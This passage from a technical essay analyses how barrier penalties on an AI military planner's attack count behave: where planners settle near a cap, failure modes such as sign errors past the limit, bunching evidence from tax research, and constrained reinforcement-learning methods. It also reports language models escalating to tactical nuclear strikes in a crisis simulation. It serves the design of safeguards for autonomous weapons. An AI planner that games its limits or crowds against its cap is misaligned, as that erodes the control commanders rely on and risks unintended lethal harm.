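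The designer calculates the weight from the desired gap and a typical stake. The weight is the stake times the gap for the log barrier, and the stake times the square of the gap for the inverse barrier. A gap of 20 and a stake of 1 give the weights of 20 and 400 in the table.

The effect of the weight depends on the rest of the objective. Suppose a software update raises the score for each radar from 1 point to 10 and leaves the weight at 20. The planner's priorities among targets stay the same, but it now settles at 98 actions instead of 80. Anyone who inspects the weight must therefore also inspect the scores, and check both again after each update.

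### What goes wrong with infinity

Planning software can cross a barrier that rises to infinity, even though this is impossible in theory. The software examines only some of the possible counts, so it can pass from one side to the other without evaluating the penalty in between.

With a weight of 20 and a stake of 1, Newton's method can overshoot the limit of 100 actions. From 50 actions, the formula above gives a gap of 50·(2 − 2.5) = −25, so the search jumps to 125. The same happens from any starting point below 60. The usual remedy is to halve the step until it lands inside the limit and improves the objective. Here one halving brings the search to 87.5, and the next steps lead to 80. A planner that launches salvos can also overshoot the limit. At 97 actions, a salvo of five takes the gap from 3 to −2 without passing through zero.

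*Interior-point methods* assigns the log barrier an infinite value past the limit by convention, but code that only evaluates the formula doesn't apply that convention. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the program may crash or return an error value. The inverse barrier is more dangerous because it returns an ordinary number with the wrong sign. At 101 actions, 400/g equals −400, and subtracting this penalty adds 400 points to the score. A planner that compared whole salvos would find its best score just past the limit. The code must therefore check that the gap is positive before it applies either formula.

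Steep slopes can disrupt training even inside the limit. If the count weights munitions differently, or is a forecast average, the gap can be a small fraction. At a gap of 0.01, the slope is 2,000 for the log barrier and 4 million for the inverse barrier. A learning algorithm that adjusts a planner in proportion to the slope could undo much of its earlier training in a single update.

A planner may also be over the limit when it starts planning. Suppose commanders lower the cap from 100 to 50 when the planner has taken 70 actions in the past hour. Interior-point methods handle a bad starting point by first searching for a permitted one, but a planner cannot undo its attacks. Until enough of those 70 actions are more than an hour old, every plan has an infinite penalty, including a plan to do nothing.

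### When the count is uncertain

The same thing can happen when the planner is merely unsure of the count. Suppose jamming has cut off one group of drones. The planner believes there is a 90% chance that the total is 60 and a 10% chance that it is already 105. Under the log barrier, the expected penalty for doing nothing is

0.9 × 18.3 + 0.1 × ∞ = ∞.

Launching one more attack also has an infinite expected penalty, and so does launching ten more. Every option therefore has an expected score of minus infinity, and the planner cannot rank them. Its choice then depends on how its code breaks ties. A program that keeps the first option with the highest score would choose whichever option came first on its list, whether that was to hold fire or to attack.

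A smaller weight doesn't help, because any positive multiple of infinity is still infinite. Better information doesn't help either unless it removes all doubt, because a one-in-a-million chance of having passed the limit makes the expected penalty infinite, just as a 10% chance does. If the planner models its counting errors with a bell curve, which has no upper end, every option has an infinite expected penalty, even when the planner's best estimate of the count is 10 actions.

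The log barrier still works under a milder form of uncertainty. Suppose the planner rules out having passed the limit and assigns equal probability to every gap between 0 and 10. The expected penalty is then about 66 points for the log barrier but infinite for the inverse barrier, because the inverse barrier rises too steeply near zero. Neither barrier works if the planner might already have passed the limit.

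The planner could avoid the problem by using only its best estimate of the count, but it would then ignore the chance that it had already exceeded its limit, which is the situation that calls for caution. In the jamming example, it would assume 60 actions and calculate a finite penalty, despite the 10% chance that it was already over the limit.

This argument follows from the definition of a barrier penalty, so it applies to any planner that maximises an expected score containing one. None of the works named here tests how a military planner would behave in that state.

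### Making the penalty finite

The simplest remedy is to clip the penalty at a chosen maximum. If the maximum is 100 points, the log barrier in the table reaches it at a gap of about 0.7 and stays there at every higher count. Expected penalties are then finite, so the planner can rank its options again.

Unfortunately, a clipped penalty stays at 100 points beyond the limit, however many more actions the planner takes. At 80 actions, the planner's net score is 80 − 32.2 = 47.8 points. With 200 worthwhile targets, it could attack them all and score 200 − 100 = 100. A planner that considers one action at a time would still stop at 80, but one that compares whole plans would break the limit whenever it had at least 148 targets. A maximum penalty of 1,000 points would raise that threshold to 1,048.

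A better remedy is to limit the slope instead of the total. The penalty follows the log barrier until the gap shrinks to some value δ and then continues as a straight line with the same slope:

B(g) = −μ·ln(g/L) when g ≥ δ,

B(g) = −μ·ln(δ/L) + (μ/δ)·(δ − g) when g < δ.

The second line also covers negative gaps, so the penalty is finite at every count and keeps rising beyond the limit. In the last row of the table, δ is 5. With a stake of 1 point, the planner still settles at 80 because the curve is unchanged there.

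Under this penalty, the planner in the jamming example can make a sensible choice, and it becomes more cautious as the chance that it has already passed the limit rises. One more attack adds about 0.5 points to the penalty if the true count is 60 and 4 points if it is 105. The expected addition is 0.86 points, so the planner attacks a target worth 1 point. If the chance that it has already passed the limit were 20%, the expected addition would be 1.2 points and it would not attack.

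Kervadec and colleagues introduced this continuation for neural networks because a network usually starts training outside its limits, where an ordinary barrier is undefined. Their barrier becomes a straight line with slope t when the gap falls to 1/t². This is the formula above with δ = μ².

If a designer copied their rule with a weight of 20, the switch would occur at a gap of 400. The whole range from 0 to 100 actions would then lie on the straight line, with a slope of only 0.05 points per action, and a planner with a stake of 1 would never stop. The rule suits small weights, so it works here if the designer expresses both the score and the count as fractions of 100, which reduces the weight to 0.2 and puts the switch at a gap of 4 actions. Otherwise, choosing δ directly is simpler.

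The continuation also affects the search for the best plan. Its curvature drops abruptly to zero at the switch, so the function is not twice-differentiable there, although Kervadec and colleagues describe it that way. If the score is linear too, the straight part has no curvature for Newton's method to use, and the method needs a different rule there. The guarantees based on self-concordance also no longer apply.

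The main drawback of a finite slope is that the penalty no longer rules out violations. The slope never exceeds μ/δ, which is 4 points per action in the table. If each further action is worth 5 points, crossing the limit raises the planner's score, and so does every action after that.

A smaller δ makes this less likely. Moving the switch from a gap of 1 to a gap of 0.1 raises the slope from 20 points per action to 200. But a steeper line brings back some of the problems of large slopes and makes the planner more sensitive to small uncertainties in the count. At a slope of 4, the planner in the jamming example forgoes a 1-point target once the chance of having passed the limit exceeds about 14%, while at a slope of 200 a chance of about 0.25% is enough.

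The designer can try to choose a slope above any stake the planner will meet, but this requires knowing the stakes in advance. If commanders assign 50 points to each missile launcher that threatens their headquarters, a planner with a maximum slope of 20 will keep attacking launchers past the hundredth action for as long as it can find them, unless a backstop blocks its orders.

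## Predicting where planners will settle: does clustering at the limit disappear?

If a backstop blocks those orders, the planner stops at exactly 100 actions, as does every other planner whose stake exceeds the steepest slope of its penalty. The logs then contain many hours at the cap. Whether a graded cost can prevent this depends on how the cost behaves just below the limit. Economists have worked out much of the theory for taxpayers, who face several kinds of thresholds and leave records of where they stop.

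### Kinks and notches

A *kink* is a point where the cost of one more unit jumps, and a *notch* is a point where the total cost jumps. *Bunching* (2016), a review of this research, describes kinks as breaks in the slope of the choices open to a person and notches as breaks in their level. A tax rate that rises on income above £50,000 creates a kink there. A flat fee of £1,000 for anyone who earns more than £50,000 creates a notch.

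Both cause bunching. We can see why by starting with the quadratic penalty x²/160 from the earlier comparison, without the cap. Its slope is x/80, so a planner with stake θ would stop at 80θ actions. Planners with stakes between 1 and 1.5 would spread out between 80 and 120 actions.

An extra penalty of 0.5 points for every action after the 80th creates a kink, where the slope jumps from 1 to 1.5. All the planners with stakes between 1 and 1.5 now stop at 80, because the 80th action is still worth taking and the 81st is not. A planner with a stake of 1.6 carries on, but only to 88.

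Suppose the operators instead deduct 10 points once, when the planner takes its 81st action. Without the deduction, going from 80 actions to 80θ would raise the score by 40(θ − 1)² points. That is more than 10 only if the stake θ is above 1.5, so the same planners stop at 80 as before. But a planner with a stake of 1.6 now goes all the way to 128, because actions after the 81st incur no further penalty, and no planner stops between 80 and 120. A notch therefore leaves a gap in the data above the threshold as well as a cluster below it.

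A bare cap is the extreme case, in which the penalty for the next action jumps from zero to infinity at 100. Every planner that would have gone further stops there.

### How taxpayers respond

*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010) examined US tax returns for clustering at kinks in the tax schedule. There was a clear cluster at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for people on low earnings, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could account for it. Taxpayers also clustered at the income where tax liability starts, but not at the other kinks.

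One reason may be that missing a kink costs very little. Someone who earns £100 over the threshold pays the higher rate only on that £100. Missing a notch can cost much more, and *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013) gives the example of a US tax credit for retirement savings. A married couple earning $30,000 got back 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, while a couple earning $30,001 got back 20%, so the extra dollar could cost them $600. Among couples who saved the full $2,000, one earning $30,300 had worked more than one earning $30,000 but had less to spend.

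Economists call a range like this *dominated* because nobody should choose to be in it, however much they value their free time. The people who are there anyway must be unaware of the rule or unable to adjust, so economists count them to measure these obstacles, which they call frictions.

Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, did this with the records of every personal income tax filer in Pakistan from 2006 to 2008. Each tax bracket applied its rate to a person's entire income, which created a notch at every boundary. The self-employed bunched sharply below every notch, but 50% to 80% of those in dominated ranges did not respond, and neither did about 90% of wage earners. If only one wage earner in ten responds, bunching among wage earners would be ten times as large without frictions.

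The underlying sensitivity to tax was small. Among the self-employed, a 10% rise in the share of extra income a person keeps would raise reported income by only about 1% to 3%. The piles were large anyway because notches are such strong incentives, so a planner could bunch at a notch in its penalty without being very sensitive to that penalty.

In 2008 the Pakistani government in effect replaced each notch for wage earners with two kinks at other incomes. The piles and holes around the old notches disappeared. At the new kinks, Kleven and Waseem found at most a small pile that was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the notches had caused the bunching.

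British data show a similar pattern. *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020) covers 40 years of thresholds in UK income tax and social security contributions. Company owner-managers and the self-employed bunched at kinks, but people with only employment income did not. Even where bunching at a notch would have given employees more money and more leisure, fewer than a quarter did so. Almost all who did were part-time workers, who can presumably drop a shift more easily than a full-time employee can renegotiate a salary.

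Thresholds also change what people report and build. Pakistan taxed people as self-employed, at much higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just under half. Slemrod describes a Jerusalem property tax that charged a higher rate per square metre on the whole of any flat above 120 square metres. He reports, as an anecdote, that some residents bought two adjacent flats below the threshold and knocked down the wall between them. After Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers offered a panel truck with windows and upholstered back seats. A graded penalty does not prevent this kind of response, because its slope does not affect actions that the counter puts in another category.

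### Does software have the frictions that restrain people?

Employees fail to bunch for several reasons. Some don't know the rule, some can't choose their hours, and for others the trouble of changing jobs outweighs the tax they would save. Few of these reasons apply to a planner. The penalty is part of its objective, it can stop after any action, and it recomputes its plan many times an hour with very little computation.

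Some evidence suggests that better calculation makes bunching more exact. In the standard theory, everyone who bunches at a kink lands exactly on it, but real bunches spread out on both sides. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, explain the spread by supposing that people have to choose from a few income opportunities near their target. They applied this model to South African tax records and found that small businesses with paid tax practitioners hit the threshold more precisely than other small businesses. The unadvised firms were also more likely to treat the lowest kink as a notch, possibly because they thought the higher rate applied to all of their profit. An optimising planner resembles a very well-advised firm, so it may settle even more precisely at its limit.

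Software also has frictions. A planner that launches drones in salvos of four can stop only at multiples of four. A search that runs out of time may return a plan some way from the best one, and a neural network may have learned the slope of the penalty only roughly. These frictions would spread the cluster out or shift it, but there is no particular reason to expect a shift away from the limit.

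All of this is inference from data on people and firms, because none of the works named here measures bunching by a software planner. The cautious assumption for a designer is that the planner has no frictions. In that case, the tax data understate how much it would bunch at the limit, by a factor of about ten if Pakistani wage earners are the right comparison.

### Where a single planner stops

A planner stops where the slope of its penalty equals its stake. Under a log barrier this leaves a gap of μ/θ, as the previous section showed. With a weight of 20, a stake of 1 leaves a gap of 20, a stake of 4 leaves a gap of 5, and a stake of 20 leaves a gap of 1. The three planners stop at 80, 95 and 99 actions. Under an inverse barrier the slope is μ/g², which gives

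μ/g² = θ, and so g = √(μ/θ).

With a weight of 400, the same three planners stop at 80, 90 and about 95.5. When the stake quadruples, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size under the log barrier but only to half under the inverse barrier. The inverse barrier is therefore the better choice if operators expect stakes to rise sharply in a crisis.

In both formulas the gap shrinks as the stake rises but never reaches zero, and different stakes always lead to different gaps. This removes the pile, which forms when a whole range of stakes has the same stopping point, as the stakes between 1 and 1.5 did at the kink. The slope of a barrier has no jumps below the limit, and it becomes infinite at the limit, so no stake is large enough to make a planner reach it.

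The log barrier does make planners cluster at the opposite end, at zero actions. Its slope is already 0.2 for the first action, so every planner with a stake below 0.2 takes no actions. The operators may want this, or it may surprise a commander whose planner ignores a long list of minor targets.

### What the slope has to do at the limit

Planners cluster at the cap when their stakes exceed the penalty's slope there. The quadratic penalty has a slope of 1.25 at 100 actions, so with a backstop, every planner with a stake above 1.25 ends up at the cap. The log barrier that becomes a straight line below a gap of 5 has a slope of 4, so only planners with stakes above 4 cluster there. If stakes can be arbitrarily large, any penalty with a finite slope at the limit leaves some planners clustered at it.

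The total penalty doesn't need to be infinite, though. Consider the penalty

C(x) = 2κ(√100 − √g),

where κ is a constant. Its slope is κ/√g, which tends to infinity as the gap closes, but the total at the limit is only 20κ. If κ is √20, or about 4.47, a planner with a stake of 1 stops at 80 as before, and the penalty for 100 actions is about 89 points.

No planner stops at the limit under this penalty either. Stopping g actions short of 100 loses θg points of value but reduces the penalty by 2κ√g points. As g shrinks, √g shrinks more slowly than g, so for a small enough gap the reduction in penalty exceeds the loss in value.

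A finite total penalty lets the planner rank its options even when it is unsure of the count. With an infinite total, a small chance of having passed the limit gives every option an expected score of minus infinity, as the previous section showed. The square-root penalty reaches 89 points at the limit, and the designer can continue the curve upwards from there, for example as a steep straight line. However, planners with high stakes get very close to the cap. The gap is (κ/θ)², or 20/θ² here, so a stake of 4 leaves a gap of 1.25 and a stake of 20 leaves only 0.05.

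A finite slope is enough if the stakes have a maximum. A log barrier that becomes a straight line at a gap of 1, with a slope of 20, keeps every planner with a stake below 20 away from the limit. The operators could create such a maximum by having the software reject any target value above a cap. A commander who wanted to protect a headquarters no matter what would then have to ask for a higher cap instead of just entering a larger score. This works only if the stake stays below the target's value. Destroying one radar may open a corridor to ten others, and a planner that looks ahead will include those later attacks in the value of the first.

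### Many planners with different stakes

A barrier penalty can stop planners from clustering exactly at the limit and still leave most of them close to it. How many end up close depends on how stakes vary between planners, or from hour to hour for the same planner.

Economists often describe high incomes with a *Pareto law*, which is also convenient for describing stakes. If the smallest stake is 1, the share of planners with a stake of at least θ is θ^(−α), so large stakes are rarer when the exponent α is higher. With α = 2, only 1% of planners have a stake of 10 or more, compared with 32% when α = 0.5.

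Under the log barrier with a weight of 20, a planner stops within d actions of the cap if its stake is at least 20/d. The share that does so is

(20/d)^(−α) = (d/20)^α.

For the last five actions this is (5/20)^α, or 6.25% with α = 2 and 50% with α = 0.5, with the same barrier and weight in both cases.

The exponent also determines whether planners get denser or sparser towards the limit. If α is above 1, they thin out, and hardly any are in the last action or two. If α is 1, they spread evenly over the 20 actions below the cap. If α is below 1, they become increasingly crowded towards the cap, and a chart of the log would look much as it does with bunching, even though planners with different stakes all stop at different points.

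The table gives the results for several penalties, each with a backstop at 100. In every row except the first, a planner with a stake of 1 stops at 80. The count can be fractional here. The first column of shares is for α = 2 and the second is for α = 0.5.

| Penalty | Stake of 4 stops at | Stake of 20 stops at | Share within 5 of the cap | Share exactly at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bare cap) | 100 | 100 | 100%; 100% | 100%; 100% |
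| Quadratic, x²/160 | 100 | 100 | 71%; 92% | 64%; 89% |
| Log barrier, straight below gap 5 | 95 to 100 (tie) | 100 | 6.25%; 50% | 6.25%; 50% |
| Square-root penalty | 98.75 | 99.95 | 25%; 71% | 0%; 0% |
| Log barrier | 95 | 99 | 6.25%; 50% | 0%; 0% |
| Inverse barrier | 90 | 95.5 | 0.4%; 25% | 0%; 0% |

Under both versions of the log barrier, the same share of planners, those with stakes above 4, settles within five actions of the cap. The true barrier spreads them between 95 and 100, while the straightened one puts them all at 100.

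The last column is a poor guide on its own. The square-root penalty has no pile at the cap, but when α is 2 it leaves four times as many planners in the last five actions as the straightened log barrier does. If operators want room for miscounts and delays, they should judge a penalty mainly by the share of planners within some margin of the cap.

These shares also show why an inspector can't judge a penalty by the size of a cluster. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017), in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*, show that the amount of bunching at a kink or notch reveals nothing about how strongly people respond to tax unless one can restrict how people differ from each other. Similarly, if half of all hours end within five actions of the cap, the cause could be a barrier weight of 20 with α = 0.5 or a weight of about 7 with α = 2. In the first case the penalty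 is reasonable but the planner faces many very valuable targets, while in the second the targets are ordinary and the penalty is weak. To tell these cases apart, the inspector needs a record of the stakes as well as the counts.

Nobody can predict what the exponent would be in a war, and it would probably change during one. When a battle intensifies, stakes rise for many planners at once, so the hours near the cap would come in runs, just when an adversary is watching most closely.

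### Whole numbers bring the pile back

So far a planner could stop at 98.75 actions. Real orders come in whole numbers, and this restores a pile just below the limit.

When a planner can only take whole actions, it compares its stake to the full amount that the next action adds to the penalty. Under the log barrier, an action that reduces the gap from g to g − 1 adds 20·ln(g/(g − 1)) points. The 98th action takes the gap from 3 to 2 and adds 8.1 points. The 99th takes it from 2 to 1 and adds 13.9. The 100th takes it to zero and adds an infinite amount. Any planner with a finite stake of 14 points or more therefore stops at 99 actions.

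Planners with a range of stakes now stop at each count. Those with stakes between 8.1 and 13.9 stop at 98, and all those with higher stakes stop at 99. With α = 0.5, the share of planners is 5.6% at 96 actions, 6.6% at 97, 8.3% at 98 and 26.9% at 99. This is an obvious pile, which the barrier has only moved from 100 to 99. With α = 2, the share falls as the count nears the limit, from 1.5% at 97 to 1.0% at 98 and 0.5% at 99, so the pile still exists in principle but nobody would notice it in a log.

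Launching drones in salvos makes the clustering worse. If the planner launches four at a time, the salvo that takes the count from 92 to 96 adds 13.9 penalty points, or about 3.5 per action. The next salvo would reach the limit of 100, so every planner with a stake above 3.5 stops at 96. That is 8% of planners with α = 2 and 54% with α = 0.5. The three extra actions of room may be welcome, but with α = 0.5 about half the hours in the log would end on the same number.

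No penalty entirely prevents clustering at the limit. If the 100th action adds an infinite penalty and the 99th adds a finite one, planners stop at 99 whenever the stake exceeds the penalty added by the 99th. If the 100th also adds a finite penalty, planners go to 100 when the stake is large enough. A steeper penalty curve raises the stake at which clustering begins. Under the inverse barrier, the 99th action adds 200 points, and the share at 99 with α = 0.5 drops from 26.9% to 7.1%.

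Raising the weight also helps, but it holds back the planners that were never a problem. With a log barrier of weight 200, the 99th action would add 139 points. But the first action would add 2 points, so a planner with a stake of 1 would do nothing.

The reliable remedy is again a maximum stake. If no action can be worth more than 13 points, no planner under the log barrier with a weight of 20 goes past 98, and the range of stakes at which planners stop there has an upper bound. More planners may still stop at 98 than at 97 if many stakes are close to the maximum, so operators would want to set the maximum well above routine stakes.

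This result, like the formula for the gap, follows from arithmetic. It holds for a military planner that exactly maximises a score of this form. A planner that only approximates its objective could stop elsewhere.

### Language models below the top rung

Payne's simulation of nuclear crises, in which language models chose from a 30-step ladder of actions, is the closest thing to a military test. It had no numerical cap or penalty term, but the ladder's top rung was all-out nuclear war, which one model approached several times but never chose.

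Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, across seven scenarios. In every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time, and the side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the difference. A large enough lead ended the game. Each rung had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only written descriptions of the rungs.

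In nine of the games, the scenario set no deadline and play could last 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. It rarely used tactical nuclear weapons in open-ended games but used them in every game with a deadline.

Even then it chose nothing above 950, a final nuclear warning, and reached the top of the scale only through the two accidents described earlier. One accident came after it chose 725, a campaign of multiple tactical strikes, one turn before the deadline. In its private reasoning, it described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Claude Sonnet 4 threatened strategic strikes, at 850, in 64% of its games and went no higher, with or without a deadline. Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war once.

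GPT-5.2 seems to be sensitive to a threshold. Under a deadline, it climbed most of the way up the ladder, so its restraint at lower levels was evidently weak, but it did not take the last step. A notch would have this effect if the model treats total war as far worse than anything below it. Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training may have created the reluctance, though he notes that an outsider cannot prove this.

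These results don't show that the models were gaming a limit, because no rule forbade the top rung. A model that weighed the consequences of destroying cities would also stop below 1,000, as most people would. The ladder is also coarse, with only three rungs above 725, so almost any very aggressive choice short of total war is close to the top. The observation about GPT-5.2 comes from only eight games with deadlines.

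The Pakistani reform suggests a test. When the government removed the notch, the cluster of wage earners disappeared, which showed that the notch had caused it. An experimenter could run the same crises with a ban on everything above 725, with a ban on everything above 450, and with no ban. If the models' choices collected just below each limit and spread out when there was none, the models would be bunching. If GPT-5.2 stopped at 725 in all three cases, its restraint would have some other cause.

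Whatever explains the top rung, deadlines matter for barrier penalties because they can raise the value of acting now. If a deadline made each action worth ten times as much, the planner would move from 80 actions to 98, as it did after the software update in the previous section. Trials without time pressure would not reveal this, so the operators should measure the planner's stakes under deadlines before they choose a weight.

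## Training a planner with a barrier penalty

The formulas for where a planner stops assume that it finds the best plan for its objective. A planner that searches through plans while it operates can come close to doing so. A neural network planner is instead trained beforehand, usually in simulation, and then responds to each situation as it has learned to. Whether it keeps its distance from the limit depends on how designers include the penalty in training. None of the experiments described here trained a military planner, and most used simulated robots.

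### Learning under a limit on average cost

In *reinforcement learning*, software improves by trial and error. It starts with a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training program runs the policy many times, scores each run, and adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. In the radar example, one run could be one simulated hour, with a point for each disabled radar.

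A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a limit. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ L,

where R(π) is the average total reward over the runs that the policy produces, and C(π) is the average total cost. If every order to attack costs 1, then C(π) is the average number of actions per hour, and L is 100.

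The usual definition of total cost multiplies the cost at step t by γᵗ, for some γ slightly below 1, so later costs count for less. This makes it poorly suited to a cap on actions. With one step per minute and a γ of 0.99, 150 attacks spread over the last ten minutes of the hour count as only about 87. Designers who want such a cap should use the undiscounted total.

Many methods enforce the limit by penalizing cost with an adjustable weight, called a Lagrange multiplier. The training program raises the weight while average cost is over the limit and lowers it while the average is under. The weight lags behind the policy, so the average tends to swing back and forth across the limit. Even a small change in the weight can cause this, as with the linear charge discussed earlier.

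### Interior-point Policy Optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, replaced the adjustable price with a log barrier. Their method, Interior-point Policy Optimization, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy to collect a batch of runs.
2. Use the batch to estimate the average cost and the *advantage* of each action, which is how much better it turned out than the policy's usual result in that situation.
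3. Change the policy slightly, in the direction that raises the reward plus μ·ln(L − C).

IPO handles the reward in the third step with proximal policy optimization, a popular training algorithm that discourages large policy changes in a single round.

Let g now be the gap between the limit and the average count. An action that adds 1 to the average lowers the barrier term by about μ/g, so the penalty per action rises as the average nears the limit. With a weight of 20 and a limit of 100, this penalty is about 1 point when the average is 80 and 4 points when it is 95. The penalty per action is the same for every run in the batch, even if one run contains 10 actions and another 150.

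Liu and colleagues tested IPO on simulated robots. In one task, a robot collected apples among bombs and could pick up no more than 0.1 bombs on average. In another, a robot ran around a circle without leaving a safe zone, and in a third, a two-legged robot ran under a speed limit. IPO earned more reward than constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method that restricts each update to policies it predicts to be safe. IPO also kept the limited quantity, such as bombs collected, lower than CPO did, but CPO converged faster. Consistent with the theory, a smaller barrier weight increased both the reward and the limited quantity.

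Liu and colleagues also use interior-point theory to derive a bound: m limits with weight μ reduce the reward by at most mμ points. However, their proof requires a convex problem, and training a neural network isn't convex, so a designer can't rely on the bound.

### Keeping every version of the policy within the limit

IPO can still break the limit during training, because it estimates the average cost from a finite number of runs and may take too large a step. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved a stronger result for a similar method, the log-barrier policy gradient. They call exploration safe if every policy produced during training keeps its average cost within the limit.

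Their algorithm also begins each round with a batch of runs. It averages the costs to estimate the gap, and estimates how the reward and the cost would respond to small changes in the policy. To get a direction, it divides the cost response by the gap, multiplies the result by the weight and combines that with the reward response. It then moves the policy in that direction by a step short enough not to cross the limit. With high probability, every policy along the way is safe and the last one is close to the best that this type of policy can achieve.

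According to *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), this guarantee depends on the barrier together with a safe starting policy, rules for the step size and the number of samples, and assumptions about the quality of the feedback.

The safe start matters because the penalty for each additional action, μ/g, turns negative beyond the limit. Unless the code first checks that the gap, g, is positive, it will then reward each additional action, much as the inverse barrier did at 101 actions.

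A safe start is easy to find for a cap on attacks, since a planner that never attacks never exceeds the cap. An untrained network may still exceed it, though. If the network decides every ten seconds whether to attack, and initially does so with equal odds, it will average 180 attacks an hour. Lowering the initial probability of attacking to 5% reduces the average to 18. A safe start is harder to find when the planner must also meet a minimum, such as intercepting most incoming missiles.

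Accurate estimates matter most near the limit. Suppose the number of actions varies between runs with a standard deviation of 20, and the program averages 100 runs. The estimated average is then typically off by about 2. If the true average is 80, this hardly matters, because the estimated penalty on each additional action is between 0.91 and 1.11 instead of 1. If the true average is 97, the same error gives a penalty of 4 or 20 instead of 6.7. In about 7% of rounds, the estimate is more than 3 too high, which puts it above the limit of 100 and makes the penalty negative. Cutting the typical error to 0.5 would take 1,600 runs per round.

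The guarantee therefore requires many samples. In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy, so halving the shortfall takes about 64 times as many samples. The factor is 16 for a comparable method that keeps violations at zero only on average over the course of training.

Whether it is worth keeping a planner within its limit throughout training depends on where it trains. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) distinguishes safe exploration, where the policy has to respect the limit during training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy has to. Safe convergence is enough if a military planner trains in a simulator, because exceeding the limit there harms nobody. Safe exploration becomes important if the planner keeps learning from real operations.

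### Putting the limit at an infinite distance

A *trust region* is the set of policies close enough to the current one for the training program to consider in the next update. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) changed how the program measures closeness, so that a policy at the limit is infinitely far from any policy inside it. The trust region then contains only safe policies. They call the method constrained trust region policy optimization, or C-TRPO.

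In the logarithmic version, the added distance is

D = r − ln(r) − 1,

where r is the fraction of the gap that would remain after the update. An update that uses up half the gap has a distance of 0.19, one that uses up 90% has a distance of 1.40, and one that uses up the whole gap has an infinite distance. If the program allows a distance of 0.19 per update, the average count can rise from 80 to 90, then to 95, then to 97.5. It gets ever closer to 100 without reaching it.

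Here the barrier restricts the updates but leaves the objective unchanged, so nothing keeps the final policy away from the limit. Milosevic and colleagues consider this an advantage over ordinary penalties, which sacrifice some reward. They prove that an idealised version converges to the best policy within the limit. For an operator who wants the planner to stop at 80, the method has the same drawback as a barrier weight that shrinks during training.

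The guarantee assumes that the average cost is known exactly. Estimation errors can still push the policy over the limit, so C-TRPO includes a recovery mode that ignores the reward and only reduces the cost. In the experiments, this mode ran until the cost fell below 80% of the limit. Over eight simulated robot tasks, C-TRPO ended within the limit and earned rewards close to those of the best of nine other methods. One of those methods, P3O, had fewer and smaller violations during training, but it earned less because it stayed well below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues treat this margin as a weakness, but a commander worried about miscounts might prefer it.

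Their 2025 method builds the same idea into proximal policy optimization. It penalizes any update that would use up more than a set fraction of the remaining gap. This makes the method simpler to run, and it still works when the policy starts outside the limit.

### How barrier methods compare with newer ones

Yang and colleagues' preemptive penalty is a log barrier with the straight-line continuation described earlier. They trained four simulated robots to move fast under a speed limit and set the allowed cost at half that of an unconstrained robot. Averaged over six random starts, their method earned the most reward and stayed within the limit on all four robots. FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian, which have no barrier, each exceeded the limit on three of the four.

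The results also varied less with the preemptive penalty. For the HalfCheetah robot, with a limit of 450, the average cost was 432 ± 16 with the preemptive penalty and 515 ± 294 with TRPO-Lagrangian. Across the four robots, the penalty's final cost was between 94% and 96% of the limit, which would correspond to 94 to 96 actions under a cap of 100. The penalty may not be the only cause of these results, because the method also gives the robot a bonus for certain kinds of exploration near the limit. Yang and colleagues did not compare the method with IPO.

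*CSPO*, by Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), includes IPO in a larger comparison. Their method, Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, uses an adjustable penalty weight and adds a correction only when the policy is over the limit. The correction depends on how strongly the cost responds to changes in the policy, which helps avoid overshooting. They tested the method against eleven others on nine tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The table shows the average cost over the last 100 rounds of training for three of the methods.

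| Task | IPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 | 18.0 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 | 15.9 | 18.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.8 | 15.3 | 15.5 |
| Hopper | 27.1 | 23.2 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer | 25.6 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| CarButton | 34.7 | 34.8 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 | 28.3 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 28.6 | 28.9 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 | 24.8 | 23.7 |

IPO exceeded the limit in eight of the nine tasks, although in Hopper and Swimmer the excess was within the margin of error. C-TRPO exceeded it in three and CSPO in none. A barrier that is infinite in theory therefore did not keep the average cost below the limit in practice. Belouadah and colleagues note that IPO needs a starting policy within the limit, so a starting policy outside it could explain the result. Noisy estimates could also explain it, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

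Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO and chose different settings of it for the running and navigation tasks, which may have helped it. On HalfCheetah, FOCOPS earned about 40% more reward than CSPO while staying within the limit. CSPO also passed through unsafe policies during training. On Humanoid, a violation lasted an average of 6.2 rounds where the cost was most sensitive to changes in the policy, and 2.3 rounds where it was least sensitive.

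CSPO's final costs are a mixed result for a military planner. In five of the nine tasks, they were within 2 of the limit. The benchmark ranks highest the method that earns the most reward without exceeding the limit, so it treats any remaining gap as unused reward. A designer who picks a training method by its benchmark ranking may therefore get a planner that operates just below its limit.

### Why an average limit is not a ceiling

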